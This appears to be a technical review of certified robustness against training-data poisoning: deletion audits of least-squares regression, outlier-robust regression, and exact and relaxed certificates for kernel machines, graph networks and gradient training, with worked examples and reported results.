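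Moitra and Rohatgi tested the algorithms on Boston Housing, a dataset of 506 neighbourhoods, using two features at a time. For 116 of the 156 regressions, the upper and lower bounds were within a factor of two. In one, they regressed house prices on the crime rate and the share of land zoned for large lots. A greedy heuristic deleted 90% of the rows to change the sign of the zoning coefficient, although deleting 27% is enough. Those 27% are the only rows with any such zoning, so the coefficient is undetermined without them. The certified lower bound on the share of rows that must be deleted was 8%.

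### Branching, and a bound from fourth moments

Freund and Hopkins keep the weights at 0 or 1 and give the equations to Gurobi, a commercial branching solver that bounds the products wᵢθⱼ with McCormick envelopes. Gurobi found exact solutions for seven trials of small loans in about two and a half minutes in total. The trials had 961 to 16,560 rows each, and the fewest deletions that changed the sign of the estimated effect ranged from 1 to 15 across the trials. On more than 90% of the Boston Housing regressions, the solver's upper and lower bounds were within 1% of each other.

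The solver did much worse with four features. On 1,000 synthetic rows with a clear linear trend, it found a set of 409 rows whose deletion changes a coefficient's sign, but after a minute it had not proved any useful lower bound.

Without a lower bound, researchers can easily overestimate how robust a result is. A study of incarceration reported that changing its conclusion would require deleting at least 19% of its 504 rows, but it relied on a heuristic that only finds upper bounds. Freund and Hopkins found 28 rows, under 6% of the data, whose deletion changes the conclusion. They solved the fractional problem, deleted every row with a weight below 1, and refitted. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) likewise turns fractional solutions into attacks by deleting low-weight rows and refitting.

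For datasets too large for branching, Freund and Hopkins derive a bound from moments of the data. Let H be the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over all the rows, and let rᵢ be the residuals of the original fit. Suppose that for every direction v

average of (vᵀxᵢ)²rᵢ² ≤ C₁·vᵀHv and
average of (vᵀxᵢ)⁴ ≤ C₂·(vᵀHv)².

If the adversary deletes a fraction ε of the rows, with C₂ε < 1, coefficient j moves by at most

√(C₁ε·(H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ) / (1 − √(C₂ε)).

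The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality twice, first to limit how far the deleted rows can pull the fit, which gives the numerator, and then to limit how much of the data's spread those rows can account for in any direction, which gives the denominator. In the four-row example, C₁ = 2.25 and C₂ = 7/3, so the upper bound on how far deleting one row can move the slope is 1.83, compared with a true maximum of 1.5.

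With several features, finding the best C₂ means maximizing a fourth-degree polynomial over v. Freund and Hopkins relax this problem by replacing the products of pairs of entries of v with an arbitrary vector of d² numbers, so that the maximum can be computed from a largest singular value. On the synthetic dataset, this takes less than a second and certifies that changing the sign requires at least 102 deletions, while the best known attack uses 409. On the loan trials, it never certified a lower bound above 3 deletions.

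### Bounds for larger regressions

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, treat the main effect of a deletion exactly and use inequalities only for the rest. They first rescale the features so that Σxᵢxᵢᵀ is the identity matrix. Let zᵢ be the component of xᵢ in the direction of interest. Deleting a set T moves the fit in that direction by

Σrᵢzᵢ over the rows in T, plus a correction.

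Sorting the values rᵢzᵢ gives the exact maximum of the first term. The correction arises because deleting rows also changes the matrix that least squares inverts, and it is at most

Mₖ(rᵢxᵢ) · Mₖ(zᵢxᵢ) / (1 − Mₖ(xᵢ⊗xᵢ))

if the denominator is positive. Here Mₖ(vᵢ) is the length of the longest sum of k of the vectors vᵢ, and xᵢ⊗xᵢ lists the products of all pairs of entries of xᵢ.

Finding Mₖ is another hard subset problem. The squared length of a sum of rows is the sum of the inner products over all pairs of those rows. Rubinstein and Hopkins relax the problem by allowing a different set of k partners for each chosen row, so the relaxed problem can again be solved by sorting. Their algorithm, ACRE, takes time of order n²d + n² log n.

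In the four-row example, ACRE's bound for one deletion is 0.375 + 1.125 = 1.5, which is exact. For two deletions the bound rises to 2.02, although the true maximum is still 1.5. All of the excess comes from relaxing M₂, since the exact M₂ would give a bound of 1.5.

ACRE fails when features encode categories such as countries. Deleting every row from one country makes the matrix singular, and the denominator in the correction is no longer positive. A second algorithm, OHARE, subtracts each category's averages before fitting the other features, and then uses dynamic programming to find the worst way to divide the k deletions among the categories. This gave the first useful lower bounds for several well-known economic datasets:

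| Regression | Rows | Features | Deletions needed to change the sign: lower bound | Smallest known set | Lower bound from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loans, Bosnia | 1,195 | 2 | 13 | 13 | Freund and Hopkins |
| Small loans, Mexico | 16,560 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Freund and Hopkins |
| Synthetic | 1,000 | 4 | 102 | 409 | Freund and Hopkins |
| Cash transfers, non-poor households, period 9 | 3,769 | 18 | 17 | 21 | Rubinstein and Hopkins |
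| Cash transfers, poor households, period 10 | 10,368 | 18 | 178 | 555 | Rubinstein and Hopkins |
| Oregon health insurance, one of seven outcomes | 23,361 | 18 | 77 | 257 | Rubinstein and Hopkins |
| Economic growth reported by dictatorships | 3,895 | 209 | 29 | 110 | Rubinstein and Hopkins |

The OHARE runs took between 4 seconds and about 9 minutes on one processor core. Memory is a tighter constraint because the algorithm stores several n × n matrices. The largest run used 52 GiB.

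### Replacing rows instead of deleting them

Overwriting rows is harder to audit because the original values are gone, so deleting the poisoned rows would recover only part of the clean data. Klivans, Kothari and Meka (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression*, therefore change the learner instead of bounding the damage to ordinary least squares. The adversary sees all the training rows and then replaces a fraction ε of them with arbitrary values. The learner tries to predict new clean data well.

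Let (uᵢ, vᵢ) be the rows that the learner receives. Klivans and colleagues search for weights w, parameters θ and a guess (xᵢ′, yᵢ′) at the clean dataset:

minimize (1/n) Σ(yᵢ′ − θᵀxᵢ′)²
subject to Σwᵢ = (1 − ε)n and, for every i,
wᵢ² = wᵢ, wᵢ(uᵢ − xᵢ′) = 0, wᵢ(vᵢ − yᵢ′) = 0.

Rows with wᵢ = 1 keep their received values, and the learner may replace the others with anything. Since the learner can always choose replacements that have zero loss, this amounts to finding the (1 − ε)n rows that a linear model fits best. The problem is nonconvex and NP-hard in general.

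The sum-of-squares method relaxes the problem to an SDP. It extends lifting from products of two variables to products of more, up to a chosen degree. The new variables stand for the averages of these products over a distribution of solutions. An SDP cannot efficiently enforce that such a distribution exists, so it enforces two weaker conditions. The average of every squared polynomial of low enough degree must be nonnegative, and the constraints must hold on average, even when multiplied by other low-degree polynomials. The learner then uses the average of θ as the model.

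A low value for this program does not by itself guarantee a good model. In the four-row example with ε = 1/4, the program discards (3, 9) and fits the other rows perfectly with a slope of 1. If (3, 9) was genuine, that model has a mean squared error of 9 on the clean data, compared with 2.25 for ordinary least squares.

### The moment conditions and the proof

To rule out such failures, Klivans and colleagues assume that the clean features do not depend too heavily on a few extreme rows. For an even number m ≥ 4 and a constant C, every direction v must satisfy

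E[(vᵀx)ᵐ] ≤ (C·E[(vᵀx)²])^(m/2).

This property is called hypercontractivity. The relaxation can use it only if the inequality is also certifiable, meaning that the right-hand side minus the left is a sum of squares of polynomials in v. Klivans and colleagues require this for lower even orders too. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on the corners of a cube qualify.

Some condition of this kind is necessary. Suppose that a feature is zero except in a fraction p of the rows, where it has the same large value. If p is at most ε, the adversary can overwrite every row that contains information about the feature's coefficient. With m = 4, the condition requires p ≥ 1/C², so an adversary with ε below 1/C² cannot overwrite all of these rows.

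Let θ* be the best linear model for clean data and opt its mean squared error. If Cε^(1−2/m) is below a fixed constant and there are enough training rows, then with high probability the learned model's mean squared error on new clean data is at most

(1 + cCε^(1−2/m))·opt + cCε^(1−2/m)·(E[(y − θ*ᵀx)ᵐ])^(2/m) + τ.

Here c is an unspecified constant and τ is an error that more data can make as small as desired. The result also assumes that responses are bounded and that the model's predictions are clipped to the same range. For m = 4, the damage is of order √ε. The paper's informal theorem omits the square root on the fourth moment, so the units of its two sides don't match.

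The proof compares the clean data with the learner's guess. Each differs from the received data in at most εn rows, so they agree with each other on at least (1 − 2ε)n rows. On those rows, any θ has the same loss in both datasets. Hölder's inequality bounds the clean loss on the remaining rows by

(2ε)^(1−2/m) · (average of (yᵢ − θᵀxᵢ)ᵐ)^(2/m).

The second factor could be large if a few clean rows had very large residuals, but hypercontractivity limits it to a multiple of C times the clean loss of θ plus a term for the residuals of θ*. The clean loss then appears on both sides of the inequality, and if ε is small enough, one can collect it on the left. This bounds the clean loss of θ in terms of its loss on the guess. The true clean data are a feasible guess, so the minimum loss is at most the loss of θ* on those data.

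The argument above applies to actual solutions, but the SDP returns only averages that may not come from any solution. Klivans and colleagues show that each step, including Hölder's inequality, has a low-degree sum-of-squares proof, so the SDP's averages satisfy the same final inequality. Since squared loss is convex in θ, the loss at the average θ is at most the average loss.

### Running times and newer algorithms

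The running time is polynomial for a fixed m, but the polynomial is far too large to be practical. With 1,000 rows and four features, the program has 6,004 variables. A matrix indexed by products of at most two variables would already have 18 million rows and columns, and the proof uses products of higher degree. Rubinstein and Hopkins, who audited regressions with over 20,000 rows, consider these algorithms unusable in practice because they rely on such SDPs.

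Later work improved the error bounds. According to *RobustLDS* (2026), Bakshi and Prasad (2021) used another sum-of-squares program to reach the best possible rates under hypercontractivity. *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* (2025) adds the constraint that θ solve least squares on the substituted data, which puts the learner's optimality condition inside the relaxation. Its error bound has nearly the best possible dependence on the poisoned fraction.

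How much data an efficient algorithm needs is still unknown, even for Gaussian features with unknown covariance. According to *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026), an exponential-time method achieves the optimal error from about d/ε² rows. This error is of order σε, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. An earlier polynomial-time algorithm needs about d²/ε² rows and has an error of order σε log(1/ε). The 2026 paper gives a faster algorithm for the Gaussian case.

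### A guarantee for one dataset or for a distribution

ACRE's bounds are valid for any dataset and can be compared numerically with the result of an attack. If the data are badly behaved, the auditor can see the gap between the upper and lower bounds widen. But the certificate covers only how far deletions can move the fit to this dataset, so a coefficient can hold up under every allowed deletion and still be wrong because of how the data were collected.

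The guarantee of Klivans and colleagues covers predictions on new data, which are usually what a learner cares about. However, it depends on assumptions about the clean data, which the learner never sees separately from the poison. Moitra and Rohatgi object to using such assumptions in an audit, since an audit should help test assumptions. Freund and Hopkins's fourth-moment condition is the same kind of inequality, but they can compute C₂ because their bound concerns the dataset in hand.

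Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025) prove in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* that, with high probability, deleting a vanishing fraction of rows barely moves the least-squares fit when the rows are independent draws from a light-tailed distribution with a well-conditioned covariance. If the adversary can delete a constant fraction, the fit moves by an amount that does not vanish with more data.

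Their theorem for Gaussian data gives a bound with explicit constants, but the bound can be very loose. For 1,000 rows, 10 deletions, and one feature and noise that each have unit variance, the theorem's bound on the change in slope is above 14. Their formula for the limiting change as the number of rows grows gives about 0.04. They prove that this formula is a lower bound and conjecture that it is exact. In their simulations with 1,000 rows and one feature, ACRE's upper bound was at most 1.3 times the formula's value when the adversary deleted up to 5% of the rows. With 200 features, ACRE's bound was quite loose once the adversary could delete about 3%.

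The theorem also helps explain why some published results are fragile. In the cash transfer data, the rows whose deletion reverses an estimate include households with consumption 13 to 33 standard deviations above the mean, so the light-tail assumption fails. Azar and colleagues refitted these regressions with the Huber loss, which grows linearly instead of quadratically for large residuals. For non-poor households in period 10, a greedy search needed 162 deletions to change the sign of the Huber estimate, compared with 26 for ordinary least squares. Both numbers are only upper bounds on the fewest deletions needed. OHARE certifies that at least 20 are necessary for ordinary least squares, but it does not apply to the Huber fit.

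## Kernel machines and very wide networks: using the optimality conditions

Freund and Hopkins could give the deletion problem to a solver because d equations determine a least-squares fit, and the program can include those equations as constraints. The same approach works for any learner that solves a convex problem, because a model minimizes a convex training loss exactly when it satisfies the optimality conditions. Replacing the training problem with these conditions turns the adversary's two-level problem into a one-level problem. This keeps the adversary's real objective, such as the prediction on one test point, whereas the minimax bound for outlier filters replaced that objective with the training loss. If the training loss is nonconvex, local minima and saddle points can also satisfy the conditions, so the one-level problem is only a relaxation.

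### The conditions for a kernel machine

A kernel support vector machine compares points through a kernel, a similarity score that equals the inner product of two points after some fixed transformation. Let Qᵢⱼ be the kernel between training rows i and j, and Qₜⱼ the kernel between a test point t and row j. Training on m rows with labels ỹᵢ gives each row a weight αᵢ by solving the dual problem

minimize ½ΣΣỹᵢỹⱼαᵢαⱼQᵢⱼ − Σαᵢ subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C,

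where a larger C penalizes hinge loss more heavily. The model's output at t is pₜ = ΣỹⱼαⱼQₜⱼ, and its sign is the predicted class. Several sets of weights may be optimal, but they all give the same outputs.

This problem is convex, and αᵢ = C/2 satisfies every bound strictly, so the weights are optimal exactly when they satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. These require numbers uᵢ ≥ 0 and vᵢ ≥ 0 with

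ỹᵢpᵢ − 1 − uᵢ + vᵢ = 0
uᵢαᵢ = 0 and vᵢ(C − αᵢ) = 0

for every row, where pᵢ is the output on row i. Here uᵢ is the amount by which the row's margin exceeds 1, and vᵢ is its hinge loss. The last line, called complementary slackness, gives weight 0 to rows with a margin above 1 and weight C to rows with a margin below 1. Only rows with a margin of exactly 1 can have weights in between.

Two papers from largely the same group turn these conditions into mixed-integer linear programs. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, let the adversary change features, while Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, let the adversary flip labels. Both encode complementary slackness with two binary variables per row, sᵢ and rᵢ, and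 big-M constraints:

uᵢ ≤ Mᵤsᵢ, αᵢ ≤ C(1 − sᵢ), vᵢ ≤ Mᵥrᵢ, αᵢ ≥ Crᵢ.

For a general bilevel problem, checking that the big-M constants are large enough can be as hard as solving the problem. Here the bound αᵢ ≤ C limits every output, so for label flips Sabanayagam and colleagues can set Mᵤ = CΣⱼ|Qᵢⱼ| − 1 and Mᵥ = CΣⱼ|Qᵢⱼ| + 1 for row i.

They describe these constants as the tightest possible, but smaller ones are valid. If uᵢ is positive, αᵢ is 0, so row i adds nothing to its own margin. If vᵢ is positive, αᵢ is C, so the row adds CQᵢᵢ to its margin. If Sᵢ is the sum of |Qᵢⱼ| over the other rows j, then Mᵤ = CSᵢ − 1 and Mᵥ = CSᵢ − CQᵢᵢ + 1 are valid, with any negative value replaced by 0.

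### Label flips: an exact program

When the adversary controls the labels, the objective contains the products ỹⱼαⱼ, and the KKT conditions multiply these by ỹᵢ as well. Sabanayagam and colleagues replace the first kind of product with an auxiliary variable zⱼ, subject to

−αⱼ ≤ zⱼ ≤ αⱼ and αⱼ − C(1 − ỹⱼ) ≤ zⱼ ≤ C(1 + ỹⱼ) − αⱼ.

This is the McCormick envelope, which is exact because ỹⱼ can only be −1 or 1. A second envelope, with zⱼ between −C and C, defines wᵢⱼ = ỹᵢzⱼ. The program is then

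minimize ŷₜΣzⱼQₜⱼ
subject to ΣⱼwᵢⱼQᵢⱼ − 1 − uᵢ + vᵢ = 0 for every i, the constraints above, and a limit on the number of flips,

where ŷₜ is the class that the clean model predicts. If the minimum is positive, no permitted set of flips changes the prediction. If it is negative, some set does. No step enlarges the feasible set, so the certificate is exact for the kernel machine.

The program has 3m binary variables and m² variables wᵢⱼ. Using a single product per row would also be exact, since ΣⱼwᵢⱼQᵢⱼ equals ỹᵢpᵢ, but it could make the relaxation with fractional labels looser.

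### Two rows worked through

Suppose two training rows have a single feature, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and both are labelled +1. Let C = 1 and Qᵢⱼ = xᵢxⱼ, which makes the model a linear classifier with slope θ = ỹ₁α₁ + 3ỹ₂α₂. The test point is at x = 1, so pₜ = θ. On the clean labels, α = (1, 0) and θ = 1. The second row has a margin of 3, so u₂ = 2 and α₂ = 0.

Now flip the second label. The only combination of switches that satisfies all the constraints gives the first row a margin below 1 and the second a margin of exactly 1. Setting r₁ = 1 forces α₁ = 1 and z₁ = 1. The second row's condition, with w₂₁ = −z₁ and w₂₂ = −z₂ = α₂, becomes

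3(−1) + 9α₂ − 1 = 0,

so α₂ = 4/9 and z₂ = −4/9. The first row's condition is then 1 − 4/3 − 1 + v₁ = 0, which gives a hinge loss of v₁ = 4/3. The objective is z₁ + 3z₂ = −1/3, so this flip changes the prediction.

Flipping the first label instead gives the same weights with the signs reversed, and pₜ = 1/3, so the prediction does not change. If we held the clean weights fixed, we would wrongly conclude that flipping the first label changes the prediction and that flipping the second, whose row has zero weight, has no effect.

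### Changed features: intervals for the kernel entries

When the adversary changes features, the labels are constants but the kernel entries vary. The conditions then contain products αⱼQ̃ᵢⱼ of two continuous variables, which binary variables cannot make linear. Gosch and colleagues first bound every entry separately. If the features of rows i and j can each move by a distance δ, for example, their inner product changes by at most δ‖xᵢ‖ + δ‖xⱼ‖ + δ². Passing such bounds through the kernel's formula gives an interval [Lᵢⱼ, Uᵢⱼ] for each entry. An auxiliary variable Zᵢⱼ then replaces the product, with

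αⱼLᵢⱼ ≤ Zᵢⱼ ≤ αⱼUᵢⱼ.

This relaxation is loose because it lets the kernel entries vary independently, so they need not come from any one set of features, and the relaxed kernel need not even be symmetric. Gosch and colleagues describe the step as a relaxation of the product, but the product itself causes no loss, since every permitted Zᵢⱼ equals αⱼ times some number in the interval.

In the two-row example, suppose the labels are fixed and the adversary can move x₁ by up to 0.2. The lowest true output at the test point is 0.8, reached at x₁ = 0.8. The program gives a lower bound of 0.56 because it combines Q₁₁ = 1.44, which corresponds to x₁ = 1.2, with Qₜ₁ = 0.8, which corresponds to x₁ = 0.8. This bound still certifies the prediction, but the gap could prevent a certificate for a prediction closer to the decision threshold.

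Gosch and colleagues compared their certificate with a gradient attack that differentiates through the learner's training. The two nearly agreed for small δ, and the gap grew with δ. Gosch and colleagues also prove that, for networks with linear activations, an adversary can reach the bounds on individual kernel entries. This is consistent with most of the certificate's looseness coming from the relaxation allowing combinations of entries that no single attack can produce.

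### If the solver stops early

Certification depends only on the sign of the minimum, so the solver can stop as soon as the lower bound from its relaxations is positive. If it instead finds a feasible solution with a negative objective in the label-flip program, that solution is a working attack, and retraining can confirm it. In the program for changed features, such a solution may use kernel entries that no real dataset produces, so it doesn't prove that an attack exists. If the solver runs out of time before finding either a positive bound or a negative solution, the prediction remains uncertified.

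The first relaxation, before any branching, can be loose because fractional switches weaken complementary slackness to

uᵢ ≤ Mᵤ(1 − αᵢ/C) and vᵢ ≤ Mᵥαᵢ/C.

Suppose someone has verified the second label in the two-row example, so the adversary can flip only the first. The true minimum is 1/3. With the published constants, Mᵥ is 13 for the second row, and the first relaxation gives −0.45. In that solution, the second row has a hinge loss of 2.36 but a weight of only 0.18, whereas real training would give it full weight. With the smaller constants, Mᵥ is 0 for that row because its margin can never fall below 1, and the relaxation gives exactly 1/3. The smaller constants therefore certify the prediction without branching.

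### Why a wide network behaves like a kernel machine

A gradient step on training row i moves a network's parameters along ∇f(xᵢ), the gradient of the output f(xᵢ) with respect to those parameters. To first order, this changes the output at a test point xₜ in proportion to the inner product of ∇f(xₜ) and ∇f(xᵢ). The neural tangent kernel is the average of this inner product over random starting parameters.

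In a very wide network, many parameters contribute to the output and each changes very little during training, so the gradients and the tangent kernel computed from them stay almost constant. In the limit of infinite width, the network trains like a linear model whose features are the initial gradients. If the learner minimizes the hinge loss plus a penalty on the squared weights of the last layer, it trains a support vector machine with the tangent kernel. Chen and colleagues proved this equivalence in 2021, and Gosch and colleagues extend it to graph neural networks, which classify each node of a graph using its own features and those of its neighbours.

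For a network whose narrowest layer has width w, the output differs from the kernel machine's by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. The ratio ln(w)/√w falls slowly, from 0.22 at a width of 1,000 to 0.014 at a width of one million. Sabanayagam and colleagues note that nobody has worked out the constant, so the bound cannot be computed for a particular network.

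Sosnin and colleagues write that the label certificate may therefore be incomplete for finite networks, meaning that it would miss some robust predictions. It could also certify predictions that poisoning can change, which is more dangerous. For example, if the kernel machine's worst-case output is 0.01 and the network's output can differ from it by 0.02, the network's prediction could change even though the certificate is positive. The experiments in both 2024 papers use the infinite-width kernel, so they do not show how often this happens.

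### Results on graphs

Both papers focus on graphs because graph datasets often have few labels, and the number of binary variables grows with the number of labelled rows. Their main example uses the two largest classes of Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers linked by citations. These classes contain about 1,240 papers, of which 20 have labels for training.

Gosch and colleagues certified some predictions even when the adversary could slightly change the features of every labelled paper. The graph networks had higher certified accuracy than an ordinary network that ignores citations. Certified accuracy is the share of test points that the model classifies correctly and would provably still classify correctly after the attack. Certifying one prediction usually took between a few seconds and a minute, but with all seven classes and 140 labels it took between a minute and ten hours.

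Certified accuracy under label flips varies widely between architectures. With one of the 20 labels flipped, it was 79.1% for APPNP, a graph network that spreads predictions along links; 52.8% for GraphSAGE, another graph network; and 22.7% for the network that ignores citations. With four flips, the adversary could change any single prediction.

But the adversary can poison the training set only once, and the flips that change one prediction may not change another. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore also maximize the number of predictions that a single set of flips changes, using one more binary variable per test point. For a standard graph convolutional network and 50 test papers, the share of predictions that no set of flips could avoid leaving intact was as follows:

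| Labels flipped, out of 20 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions certified together | 86.4% | 55.6% | 46.8% | 43.6% | 43.6% | 41.6% | 8.4% |

Four flips can change any single prediction, but no set of four changes more than 56.4% of predictions on average. The share of predictions guaranteed not to change barely falls between three and six flips. Sabanayagam and colleagues found similar plateaus on other datasets and do not know the cause. The plateau was more pronounced in denser graphs, but it also appeared for the network that ignores links.

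This joint program took 4.2 hours on average and occasionally three days, compared with seconds to minutes for a single prediction.

With more than two classes, the learner trains one classifier per class and picks the highest output, which multiplies the number of binary variables. On Citeseer, another citation network, with 120 labels and six classes, one label flip reduced the certified accuracy of the graph convolutional network from 66% to 10.7%. A faster relaxation lets the adversary choose different flips against each classifier. It also gave 10.7%, and it was never more than 0.6 percentage points below the exact result in the reported comparisons. On the full Cora-ML dataset, the exact program was too slow, while the relaxation took about 20 minutes per prediction.

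### Certificates for larger training sets

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, avoid the mixed-integer program by choosing C so small that

CΣⱼ|Qᵢⱼ| ≤ 1 for every row i.

No margin can then exceed 1, whatever the labels, so αᵢ = C is optimal for every row. The output at a test point is C times ΣỹᵢQₜᵢ, so flipping a label changes it by a fixed amount. The best attack therefore flips the labels with the largest contributions first, and sorting the contributions gives the exact certificate for two classes.

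In the two-row example, the condition requires C ≤ 1/12. The rows contribute 1 and 3 to the sum, so, as before, flipping the second label changes the prediction and flipping the first does not. Once C is this small, reducing it further only rescales the output. The model is then a vote in which each training row is weighted by its similarity to the test point, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues acknowledge that this may reduce accuracy on clean data.

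They apply the same idea to kernel regression, which minimizes squared loss with a penalty of weight λ. Its optimality conditions are linear equations, and the output is

pₜ = qₜᵀ(Q + λI)⁻¹ỹ,

where qₜ lists the kernel values between the test point and the training rows. Each label again has a fixed effect, so there is no need for a small C, but the learner must compute the whole kernel matrix.

On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the small-C method certified some predictions against 1,000 label flips. The certified model is an infinitely wide network with no nonlinear activations, applied to features from another network trained without labels, so it is in effect a linear classifier on those features.

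Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certify ensembles that split the training rows into groups, train a classifier on each group, and take a majority vote. They compute how many flips are needed to change each classifier's vote, then find the fewest flips that would change the majority. The usual certificate assumes that a single flip can change any classifier's vote. With kernel regression on CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 219 flips with ten groups and 173 with 1,000 groups.

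A vote among networks trained on separate groups of labels can also certify ordinary networks of finite width, since the usual certificate doesn't require knowing how each network trains. But on graphs, each group may have too few labels to learn from. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that splitting Cora-ML's labels into 80 groups cut clean accuracy from about 79% to 40%. They restored it to around 80% by generating extra labels for each group from that group's own data. The certificate remains valid because a flipped label still affects only one group, but with 80 groups it can cover at most 40 flips.

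## Neural network training: bounding each step, or the whole run

The kernel certificates describe a neural network exactly only in the limit of infinite width. For a network of ordinary size, the training loss is nonconvex, so its optimality conditions do not identify the model that training produces. Training also usually stops before the model satisfies those conditions.

Certifiers for such networks therefore follow the training run. If the starting parameters and the order of the examples are fixed, each dataset determines exactly one final model. A certifier can then compute, step by step, a set containing every model the adversary could produce, and check the predictions of all the models in that set.

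### Bounding the parameters that poisoning could reach

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, keep an interval for every parameter of the network. The intervals start with zero width at the initial parameters. After each training step, the certifier widens them enough to cover everything the adversary could have done so far. If M(D′) is the model trained on a dataset D′, and the final intervals run from θ_L to θ_U, then

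max over D′ in F of J(M(D′)) ≤ max over θ in [θ_L, θ_U] of J(θ).

The right-hand side no longer involves the training data. It is the worst-case behavior of a network whose weights may vary within known ranges, and existing methods for checking networks can bound it. A two-class prediction is certified if the network's output has the same sign for all weights in those ranges.

The intervals form a box, which usually contains many parameter combinations that no dataset produces. As with the kernel certificates, checking each test point separately adds a second error, because the adversary can produce only one final model for all test points.

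### How poisoned rows enter the gradient

A training step subtracts η times the average gradient over a batch of b rows, where η is the learning rate. Consider one parameter, and let [Lᵢ, Uᵢ] contain row i's gradient for every model the adversary could have caused by this point, assuming that row i itself is clean. Let [L̃ᵢ, Ũᵢ] be the wider interval that applies if the adversary also alters row i. If the adversary can alter at most n rows, the average gradient is at most

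(1/b) [ΣUᵢ + the sum of the n largest values of Ũᵢ − Uᵢ].

The lower bound uses the Lᵢ and the n smallest values of L̃ᵢ − Lᵢ. The parameter's new interval runs from θ_L minus η times the upper bound to θ_U minus η times the lower bound.

The certifier picks the n worst rows separately for each parameter. Suppose a batch has four rows, n = 1, and the network has two parameters. Altering one row can raise the upper bound on the first parameter's gradient by 5, 1, 0 or 0, depending on the row, and the bound on the second's by 0, 1, 4 or 0. The certifier adds 5/4 to the first average and 4/4 to the second, although no single row can cause both increases.

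The budget also applies to each batch separately. With ten batches and n = 5, the intervals cover an adversary who alters five rows in each batch, or 50 in total, so they are valid but loose for one who alters only five rows overall. They also cover an adversary who chooses new rows and new alterations when a batch is reused in the next epoch (a full pass through the data).

If the adversary can replace a row with anything, that row's gradient has no upper bound. Sosnin and colleagues therefore require the learner to clip every entry of every row's gradient to the range from −κ to κ. The sum of the gradients is then at most nκ plus the b − n largest values of Uᵢ. Unlike the bounds for limited alterations, this certificate covers only learners that train with clipping.

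### Why the intervals grow

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) uses intervals for the data, activations, gradients and parameters. It lets the adversary move every feature of every training row and of the test input by a small distance.

Each operation in training gets an interval version. An increasing function such as a ReLU only has to be evaluated at the two ends of its interval. Multiplying a weight of 1 ± 0.1 by an input of 2 ± 0.1 gives 2 ± 0.31. These rules are fast, but they ignore any dependence between quantities. This loosens the bounds on the update θ − η × gradient, because the gradient depends on θ.

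Suppose a learner fits a single constant θ by squared loss, with learning rate η = 0.1. The update is θ − 0.1(θ − ȳ), where ȳ is the average response, and the adversary can shift ȳ by up to 0.01. This simplifies to 0.9θ + 0.1ȳ. If r is the largest distance that poisoning can have moved θ so far, the next step changes r to 0.9r + 0.001, and r never exceeds 0.01. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of θ in the original update as unrelated, so it adds their widths and gets 1.1r + 0.001. The resulting interval extends 1.16 in each direction after 50 steps and 138 after 100.

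Lorenz and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of convergence. In a simple convex problem, gradient descent moves towards the optimum θ* because θ − θ* and the gradient have the same sign. Once the interval for θ contains the optimum, interval arithmetic can no longer determine either sign, and the proof of convergence fails. They conclude that a certifier should use few steps and a small learning rate. But these recommendations conflict. In the example, cutting η to 0.01 and training for 500 steps gives about the same model, but the interval extends 1.44 instead of 1.16.

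In experiments, the method tolerated only very small perturbations. A network trained from scratch had a certified accuracy of 75% on Two-Moons, a synthetic dataset of two interlocking half circles, when every feature could move by 0.001. Certified accuracy was 60% on MNIST images of 1s and 7s when pixels could move by 0.0001, compared with about 50% for guessing. Pretraining on 100 clean examples gave better results because it shortened the remaining training.

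### Large batches and short training

The gradient bounds work best when poisoned rows make up a small share of each batch and training takes few steps. Sosnin and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units on batches of 10,000 rows to predict household electricity use. Larger batches tightened the bounds on its error, while wider or deeper networks and higher learning rates loosened them.

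They also fine-tuned the last layer of a network that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them from a disease the network had not seen. With up to about 600 wrong labels per batch (20% of the scans of the new disease), the certified accuracy stayed at or above the network's accuracy before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning was guaranteed not to lower accuracy overall.

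The certifier bounds the forward pass with both plain intervals and CROWN, a method that encloses each activation between two linear functions. The linear bounds are usually tighter, but not always when the weights are also uncertain, so the certifier keeps the tighter of the two. The whole procedure typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

For label flips on MNIST, these bounds were never better than a vote among 3,000 networks trained on separate parts of the data. However, *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) reports that they take a few seconds to run, compared with about 20 hours for the ensemble. The bounds also apply to the network that the developer would have trained anyway, whereas the ensemble is a different model.

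### Solving each step exactly

MIBP-Cert, the 2025 method of Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, replaces interval arithmetic within each step by an optimization problem. Lorenz and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small network. It has two inputs x₁ and x₂, which the adversary can set anywhere between 0 and 2, and its output is

−max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

Interval arithmetic puts the first maximum between 0 and 4 and the second between 0 and 2, so its upper bound on the output is 2. No input reaches this bound, because the first maximum is 0 only when x₁ = x₂ = 0, and the second is 2 only when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.

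The standard linear relaxation of a ReLU is tighter. It encloses the graph of max(0, u) in the smallest possible triangle. When u lies between −2 and 2, the top edge of this triangle is u/2 + 1. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, the output is at most

−(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = 1 − x₁/2 − 3x₂/2,

and the upper bound is 1. The relaxation reaches it at x₁ = x₂ = 0, where it allows the second maximum to be 1 although it is really 0.

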